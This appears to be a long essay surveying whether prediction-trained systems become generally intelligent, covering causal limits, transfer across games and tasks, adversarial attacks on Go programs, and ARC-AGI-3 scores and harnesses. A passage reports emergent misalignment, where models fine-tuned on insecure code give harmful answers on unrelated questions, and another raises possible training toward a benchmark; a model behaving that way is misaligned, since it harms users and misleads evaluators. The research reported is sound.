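A system trained only to predict storms from a barometer needle could have the lowest possible error and still have no basis for predicting what would happen if somebody pushed the needle down by hand every morning. Storms come on 67% of the days when the needle is low and on 25% of all days. If low needles caused storms, pushing the needle down every morning would bring storms on 67% of days, but if low air pressure causes both, storms would still come on 25%. Both explanations fit the table perfectly, and recording a million more days would not help distinguish them.

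This is correct, and it seriously limits learning from passive observation. It also explains one way low error can fail to carry over to new conditions, because pushing the needle changes the distribution.

One reply is that many systems don't learn only by watching. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and observes the consequences, which is closer to pushing a barometer's needle than to reading it. Text also includes many reports of other people's experiments. A model trained on physics textbooks can learn that tapping a barometer doesn't bring rain, and like most people, it can learn this without trying the experiment. Pearl's argument rules out deriving this from the table, but the textbooks contain information that the table lacks.

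That reply leaves open whether a model can work out causes that nobody has described. Theory supports part of Pearl's case. As Richens and colleagues explain, Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. An agent needs less causal knowledge to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment. If two things vary together from one moment to the next, it can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other. A system could therefore look very general in familiar surroundings and fail when they change. But in the 2024 theorem, causal knowledge is something an agent can learn, which doesn't fit well with the idea that learning systems in principle have "no intelligence".

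### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

The boldest negative claim is in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, where van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. In their view, whatever AI companies produce in the near future will be "at best decoys", and treating them as models of the mind damages cognitive science.

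"Intractable" here is a technical term. According to a report on the Dutch site Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem is that learning a model of human cognition from examples, even approximately, is NP-hard without additional assumptions about the class of models. Most computer scientists believe that any method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem needs time that grows explosively as the cases get larger. If the theorem applied to actual AI development, more data and bigger computers would soon stop helping.

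The phrase "without additional assumptions" matters because an NP-hard problem can still be solved well enough in practice. Planning the shortest route through many cities, for example, is NP-hard, but delivery companies plan good routes every day, because their maps aren't the worst cases and a nearly shortest route will do. Guerzhoy (2024) makes this kind of objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof concerns the worst case over a broad class of possible distributions, but human behaviour is one particular distribution, which may be much easier to learn. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that the problem stays hard under that definition, and account for the learning system's built-in preferences, such as the preference for simple rules that Goldblum and colleagues measured.

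Guerzhoy is right that a worst-case result can't settle this. His reply has the same limitation as the reply to no free lunch. It rebuts an argument that human-like AI is impossible but doesn't show that anyone can build it. Human-likeness may also be the wrong target if the concern is general ability or danger, since a system could do most kinds of work without thinking the way people do.

### Does lower loss mean better performance?

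Developers have spent enormous sums expecting lower loss to bring better performance. This can look odd because the predicted reductions in loss are small. On the original estimates, Chinchilla's loss was about 1.92, with a floor of 1.69. Making the model and its data ten times larger would cut the loss by only about 6%, to roughly 1.81.

Arora and Goyal explain why such a small change can matter. Most of the loss is the floor, so the relevant change is in the excess, which would halve. Their example is the well-known sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" are the councilmen. If a model is asked who "they" are and gives each group a probability of one half, its loss on that question is 0.69, all of it excess. As the excess shrinks, misunderstandings like this one have to become rarer.

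Long tasks can magnify small improvements. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90%.

Some direct evidence also comes from a 2023 study by Xia and colleagues, cited by Arora and Goyal, which followed models through training. Models that predicted text better also did better on tasks introduced by a few examples, whatever the size of the model. Performance on most tasks rose gradually, and tended to rise soonest on tasks that resembled ordinary text. The tasks that models of the time failed at were usually very unlike ordinary text.

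The correlation is loose, however. Two models with the same loss can differ in what they do well, because the loss is an average over all the text. If only one token in a million depends on some skill, going from a 50% guess to certainty on that token lowers the average loss by 0.0000007. That drop is too small to notice, but the improvement could matter a lot to someone who relies on the skill.

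Performance can also improve for reasons that the text loss doesn't measure. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason in writing before answering, spells out the word and counts one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 is a better model for this task.

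They also reproduce measurements of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Reward-based training can make a model more useful but worse at predicting text, so the more of it a model receives, the less we can infer about its abilities from its pretraining loss.

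## Has success in narrow systems led to more general ones?

No theorem settles how far a skill learned on one kind of problem carries over to another, so theory leaves the fourth step of the mimicry claim open. The history of AI provides some evidence. Some celebrated programs led to almost nothing outside their own task, while others used methods that researchers soon applied to very different problems.

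### The first-step fallacy

When a machine does something impressive, people often call it a first step towards general AI. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) points out that they said this about Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. She thinks the description assumes, without argument, that narrow and general intelligence lie on a single continuum.

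The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the inference from narrow success to general intelligence the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he wrote that AI researchers believed they had been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI" ever since their first programs, so they counted even trivial improvements as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A taller tree would bring the monkey slightly closer, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon, and climbing teaches the monkey nothing about building rockets.

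The early record supports Dreyfus. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrongly predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. According to Mitchell, the expert systems of the 1980s failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists who supplied the rules relied on common sense that they never wrote down. Dreyfus had identified common sense as the obstacle to progress along the supposed continuum from narrow to general AI.

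Mitchell extends the argument to systems that learn. A network may learn a shortcut, a statistical association that gives the right answers on the training examples for the wrong reasons. It then scores well without learning the intended concept, which it would need for a new task. She also warns against judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard people find it. DeepMind researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but Marcus replied that charades, which children can play, was much harder for AI.

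This is a good argument against treating every improvement in narrow systems as progress towards general AI, but it doesn't rule out that some are. Mitchell left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough or whether something more fundamental was missing. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to her in a forum thread with the same title as her paper, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could learn a task from a few examples.

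### A narrow player and a broader learner

Scott Alexander gave a different reply in 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One reader had written that algorithms "lack the necessary components" to become a general superintelligence. Alexander answered that "algorithm" could mean two things. A formula that recommends parole based on a prisoner's age and crime is clearly narrow, since it wouldn't make sense to ask it to play chess. A trained Go program is narrow in the same way, but the learning algorithm that produced it could also learn chess.

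He did not claim that this made the learning algorithm general. It couldn't learn to design rockets, because rocket design isn't a game a program can play against itself millions of times. He expected researchers to widen the range of things their methods could learn, from one board game to all of them, then to video games, writing and whole careers. He described systems such as AlphaGo and GPT as a "blob of learning-ability" with a way of pointing it at a problem and a lot of data. He argued that OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and draw pictures because the company had pointed much the same kind of blob at different data, not because it had made three separate breakthroughs.

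His evidence that this could lead to human-level AI was an analogy with biology. Human brains resemble rat brains but are much bigger, which suggested to him that scaling up a basic working brain produces human intelligence. He admitted that AI systems needed far more practice than people do, and that motivation and attention might require a breakthrough. Another reader, Souf, objected that he was treating all progress as a step toward AGI. Dreyfus made the same complaint, and the brain analogy doesn't fully answer it, because engineers might be scaling up something that lacks a feature all brains share.

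Still, Alexander's distinction makes the dispute easier to test. For any narrow success, we can ask whether the trained system, the method behind it, or neither was useful for the next task.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero's developers began with AlphaGo Zero, which combined a learned network with search, and removed the parts that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. The developers dropped this because it isn't true of chess, where pawns move only forward. AlphaZero also allowed for draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that the settings were the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from the amount of random exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

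In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and won 90 games and lost eight against the shogi program Elmo. It also won by 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Giving up the Go-specific trick therefore hadn't made it weaker than that version, though the developers eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a single approach could be both general and strong.

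The researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random parameters, so nothing learned from Go helped with chess. The Go network could not have attempted a chess move, since its inputs and outputs represented points on a 19 × 19 board. Only the method transferred, between games that have a lot in common: two players, a full view of the board, fixed rules, a clear result and unlimited practice.

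AlphaZero also needed the programmed rules of each game to work out where a line of play would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces those rules with a model it learns. The model has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. The second takes this list and a possible action, and outputs a new list and a predicted reward. The third uses any such list to estimate which actions are promising and how well the game will go. By applying the second part repeatedly, MuZero can search several moves ahead without knowing the rules, although in board games it still receives the legal moves for the current position.

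MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The researchers also trained it on 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero could not have played. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median score was 2,041%. It beat the human testers at 51 of the games but failed completely at some of the other six. In Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero scored 0 and the human 4,753. A player has to do many things right in that game before scoring any points, so a method that learns from rewards may never get one to learn from. In a skiing game, MuZero did worse than random play.

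MuZero also trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A variant that reused past experience trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was only 731%. The researchers again trained a new set of parameters for each game.

### One network for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) wanted one network with one set of parameters to do everything. Their system, Gato, was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. To make this possible, they converted all the data into tokens, as in a language model. For instance, they sorted the forces at a robot's joints into 1,024 bins and treated each bin as a token. Gato learned by imitation, mostly from recordings of specialist programs that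 had each learned a single task.

Gato got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's level on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. But it did worse on Atari than a network of the same size that trained only on Atari. Gato reached the human average on 23 games, while the Atari-only network beat that average on 44 out of 51. The researchers suggested that a larger Gato might do better, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

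A single network could in principle hold 604 unrelated skills, so Reed and colleagues also tested whether learning some tasks helped with others. They left four tasks out of the training data, then gave a smaller version of Gato some demonstrations of each one and trained it further. They compared it with networks that had trained on less varied data or had no earlier training at all. The results differed from task to task:

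- In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, training on all the other data worked best. Training on text and images alone gave no benefit.
- In a simulated assembly task for a robot arm, training on all the data again worked best, but text and images alone made the results worse.
- In a task that involved finding apples in a 3D world, training on similar 3D tasks was already enough to approach the maximum score. Text and images helped too, possibly because the scenes looked fairly natural.
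- In Atari boxing, earlier training didn't help at all, and a network with random parameters seemed to learn better. The researchers suspected that the game looked too different from everything else.

The full-sized Gato did better in a test with a real robot. All its earlier stacking data showed a red block going on a blue one. After further training on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's further training also included some simulated demonstrations, so its earlier experience may not explain the whole difference.

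| System | What carried over to other tasks? | What did a new task require? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Little beyond the general idea of search | New evaluation features and largely new hardware |
| AlphaZero | The method | The rules, a way to represent moves, and training from scratch |
| MuZero | The method, to a wider range of games | A simulator to practise in, some changes to settings, and training from scratch |
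| Gato | The parameters, with a benefit that ranged from large to none | Demonstrations and some further training |

### What superhuman Go programs miss

These systems also show that a program can score very highly on a task and still fail badly at it in some situations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they were not good at Go, because they led it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the approach also worked on other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment.

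KataGo was strong against ordinary opponents, but its strength had been measured in ordinary games. An opponent who looks for weaknesses produces positions that are rare in those games, and the statistical guarantees for test scores don't cover such a change in positions. Several programs shared the weakness, so it probably isn't a quirk of one program's training.

Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained against their attack still had the core weakness. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one.

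This supports Mitchell's claim that a system can succeed without having learned the concept its developers had in mind. It also counts against the fourth step of the mimicry claim, which implies that such results are irrelevant to general systems. Go has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result, and Go programs already play at a superhuman level. If defences fail under those conditions, there is little reason to expect reliability to be easy to achieve in a system that handles open-ended requests from strangers.

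### What changed with language models

Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for a useful demonstration of most tasks, so Reed and colleagues had to change its parameters to teach it anything new. An LLM can often start on a new task through in-context learning, without such a change, so it can translate a letter, explain a contract and correct a program with the same parameters.

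Most of the breadth of language models came from their training data, not from combining separate programs for tasks such as translation, chess and spam filtering. Predicting the next token is a single narrow objective, but text contains examples of an enormous number of tasks, and a network that predicts all of it well has to handle many of them.

Narrow systems did contribute methods to more general ones. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for machine translation, and it became the basis of nearly all LLMs, as well as Gato. The translation program was about as narrow as a Go-playing program, but it was a first step towards general systems because its architecture could be reused, not because it translated well. Some older translation programs were also useful, but their hand-written rules contributed little to later systems.

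An LLM can do many tasks, but this doesn't show how closely its abilities are connected. One way to find out is to train it further on a narrow subject and check how its behavior on other subjects changes.

### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models, all of which did well at mathematics. Most failed to carry their gains over to other kinds of task. The models that succeeded had usually learned from rewards rather than by imitating worked solutions.

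But those models also differed in size, design and training data. To separate the effect of the training method, the researchers took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and trained copies of it on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The researchers then tested both on four mathematics benchmarks, on four that required other kinds of reasoning (science questions, programming, planning and medical questions) and on four that required little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The average scores, in per cent, were:

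| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated worked solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Learned from rewards | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Imitation and rewards both greatly improved the model's mathematics. On other reasoning tasks, imitation raised the planning benchmark score from 10.7% to 68.6% but barely changed the average on the other three benchmarks, from 36.6% to 37.5%. Rewards raised that average to 46.2%. On tasks that needed little reasoning, imitation cut the model's score by more than half, while rewards improved it.

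The imitating model may have gone wrong by carrying habits from maths problems into other tasks. Huan and colleagues asked the retrained models to write a resignation email, then checked how the original model would have ranked each token they chose. In the imitating model's email, 158 tokens had shifted in rank, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long attempt at a maths problem. Only 14 had shifted in the email from the model that learned from rewards. They conclude that rewards change a model more selectively, which leaves its other abilities intact.

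The experiment is good evidence that narrow training can improve or worsen unrelated skills, but weaker evidence that training on mathematics teaches a model to reason in general. The original model had only been pretrained, and some of its scores, such as 10% on the conversation benchmark, were so low that it may have been failing to answer in the expected form. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to give a usable answer. The controlled comparison also used a single family of models, with 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems.

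### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a more worrying kind of transfer, in work that later appeared in Nature. They trained language models further on examples of insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. (A model is misaligned if it behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers intended.)

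If skills and tendencies in an LLM were as separate as AlphaZero's Go and chess networks, training it on bad code would lead only to more bad code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why emergent misalignment is broad and why it is uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others.

Another set of parameters might have fit the narrow examples equally well without the harm elsewhere. The researchers looked for such a set by varying the training schedule for one narrow dataset. No run clearly behaved better on other subjects while fitting the examples as closely. Such a set may still exist, but the result suggests that ordinary training won't easily find it.

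Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations on the test questions before the narrow training. From these alone, they could predict to some extent how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The damage therefore seems to depend partly on how the model already represented each question. The narrow training also changed activations on the training examples and on the unrelated questions in considerably overlapping ways. This is consistent with a single internal change affecting both, but only an intervention could confirm it.

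### Which narrow successes are informative?

How well a system does its one task is a poor guide to whether it will lead to more general systems. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with an evaluation function that was useless for anything but chess. Stuart Dreyfus compared claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards reaching the moon, and the comparison is fair for a program like Deep Blue. A more useful measure is how much of the work people would have to redo for the next task. For Deep Blue, they would have had to redo nearly all of it. AlphaZero needed only a few descriptions of the new game and a new training run, and an LLM sometimes needs only a sentence in the prompt.

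By this standard, AlphaZero was informative mainly about problems where a system can practice quickly and a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming. It was much less informative about jobs such as running a company, where a single attempt can take years.

So the fourth step of the mimicry claim is too strong. Some narrow successes revealed methods that work much more widely, and narrow training can even change how an LLM behaves on other subjects. But Souf's objection still matters, because extending a method from Go to video games doesn't show where it will stop working. The only way to find out how far a general system's abilities reach is to test it on many different tasks, including some its developers did not prepare it for.

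## How general are current systems, and how is that measured?

Testing a system on many tasks produces a list of scores, but judging generality from that list requires a further method. Researchers have counted how many human abilities a system has, looked for a common factor behind its scores, and measured the length of the tasks it can finish and how quickly it learns something new. Because these methods can give very different results for the same system, people who agree on every test score can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

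### Counting abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten broad abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability makes up 10% of a total AGI score, and the tests are adapted from ones for people. For example, a tester might check long-term memory by asking for an address mentioned earlier in the day, or check for invented facts by asking what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never happened.

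| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total, out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

The total hides the fact that GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that strength in one area shouldn't make up for a severe weakness in another, since in people such a weakness usually causes serious problems overall. It compares models using a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. If *s* is the share of the marks a system gets for each ability, a standard average of this kind is

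score = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, GPT-5's score is the ordinary average, 57%. With *p* = 0.5, the figures in the table give about 49%. As *p* approaches zero, a zero on any one component brings the whole score to zero. The appropriate average depends on what the score is for. For example, someone who wants a letter translated doesn't care whether the translator will remember it next week, but an employer would.

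According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition sets a precise standard of comparison but doesn't specify whether a system may wait to be prompted. A system that planned a trip perfectly whenever asked, but did nothing otherwise, could get full marks for planning.

The scores in the table are also becoming outdated. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. A year later, the best models were doing something very similar in unfamiliar games.

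### Looking for a common factor

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single factor, *g*, behind all of them. In a typical set of tests, one factor accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran the same kind of analysis on language models. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. For the 19 models with complete results on five of the benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. He also describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a factor accounting for about 66% of the variation. They called it "achievement" because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems.

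The size of the factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair of *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the main factor accounts for

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variation. For five unrelated tests, that is 20%. If each pair has a correlation of 0.71, it is 77%.

On this measure, language models look more unified than people, but the correlations between their scores may come from differences in model size and training data. A bigger model trained on more text has usually seen more algebra, law and Python than a small one, so it will tend to score higher in all three subjects, even if it uses separate mechanisms for each.

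Krakauer names other possible causes. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, companies train on overlapping collections of text, and they work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. When he removed the trend over time, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. So release dates explain part of the pattern, but models released in the same month can still differ greatly in size and data. We would expect a common factor if models had a general ability, but also if they had hundreds of separate abilities that all grow with scale. Psychologists have had the same argument about *g* in people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson proposed that it could arise from many overlapping small abilities.

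Krakauer also thinks that the factor is breaking up as companies specialise. Its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 on, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a change. After he subtracted the common factor, the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. That average is weak evidence because the subtraction nearly guarantees it. When five tests have about equal weight in the factor, the five remainders for each model add up to roughly zero, so their average correlation has to be near −0.25. The pairs of tests that are still positively correlated (advanced mathematics with science, and school arithmetic with programming) are more informative, but the data cover only 19 models.

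The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts models on a single scale. It jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The index is useful for tracking progress, but it can't show that general ability exists, because the method assumes that one number per model is a good summary.

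### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Skilled people do a set of tasks while METR records the time they need, and models then attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, roughly following a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is the steepness of the curve, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, a model would succeed at 86% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Someone who needed an 80% chance of success could rely on it only for tasks of up to 30 minutes.

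The horizon refers to human working time, and the model may take much less or more. It is a good measure of whether a system can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, but not of breadth. For example, a chess program can play a game that would take two people six hours. METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields, so a long horizon on them doesn't show that a model could handle a lease negotiation that would take a person just as long. The method also stops working when a model completes nearly all the tasks, because the task length at which it would succeed half the time is then longer than any task that anyone has timed.

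### Speed of learning and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that all such scores measure skill, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. MuZero, for instance, needed the equivalent of more than ten years of continuous play to master each Atari game. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it already knows, plus some new experience, to gain skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to measure this. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

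A task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in each pair. The rule might be "keep only the largest shape and turn it red". The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The second version has the same format with harder rules.

The third version replaces grids with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a test of agents in novel, abstract, turn-based environments. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* classes the first two versions as tests of "passive" intelligence, because the test-taker's actions don't affect what it sees.

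| Version | What people achieved | Best AI score by 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (grids) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grids) | At least two people solved every task | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | People solved every game | 100% |

The AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the human figures for the grids come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would score 100%.

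The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 takes more explaining. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level that a system completes:

score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

The maximum score is 1 (100%), and later levels count for more. An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%. The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average player would also score below 100%. A score of 63% can mean that a system completed every level with about 26% more actions than that player, or that it matched the player on some levels and failed the rest.

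At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, so the models completed almost nothing.

ARC Prize then reviewed 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the models often identified what a single action did but couldn't combine such facts into an understanding of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 guessed that a game about key combinations might be Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

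Newer models soon scored higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

### One model, two scores

The same model, GPT-6 Astra, also scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

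ARC Prize ran both harnesses with six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Even at the lowest setting, Astra did far better than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. This suggests that the main obstacle was losing track of earlier work, and that Astra could work out the rules of the games well enough when it didn't have to start again from its own notes. (The Provider Adapter changes two things at once, so the results can't separate the benefit of preserved reasoning from that of condensed conversations.)

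OpenAI had already found the same problem with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes turning on the equivalent features for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then completed all six levels of the game with the container and the paint. No leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's overall result of 38.3% with the official 7.8%. But OpenAI claims only a tripling in its title, so its own starting point must have been closer to 13%, presumably because it used a different set of games.

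The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't show that people's code solved them. Some harnesses do contain such knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one by hand, and with it Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Chollet makes roughly the same distinction, objecting to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* keeps results from custom harnesses separate, including a score of 100% on the public demonstration games in July.

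The gap shows that a score measures a model and its harness together. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter figure is closer to what a customer would get. The lower score also reflects a real weakness in Astra, which could write down anything between moves but often left out what it would need. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

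Newer models have since joined Astra at the top. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one figure per model. GPT-6's is 99.95%, so the list evidently includes Provider Adapter runs, and these scores should not be compared with 62.7%.

### What a perfect score leaves open

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only players who finished the level, so people who gave up don't skew the comparison in Astra's favor. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that AI would remain less efficient than people, needing much more trial and error even when it solved a game. In its notes, Astra recorded positions, rules and planned sequences of moves in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up for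 each game. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote small programs to search mazes and predict the movements of guards.

In April, when every model scored below 1%, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By that standard there has been a lot of progress, and ARC Prize agrees, but it isn't calling Astra AGI. Unlike most other problems, the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events.

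ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside a game, while Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the system's prior experience. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would therefore look like a fast learner on ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used. Every model released since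 the ARC-AGI-3 format became public could have benefited in the same way.

### Jaggedness

People normally have uneven abilities too, but AI systems are unusual in that they can fail at tasks that seem to a person much the same as tasks they do well. Researchers call this *jaggedness*. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that such failures have persisted as models have improved.

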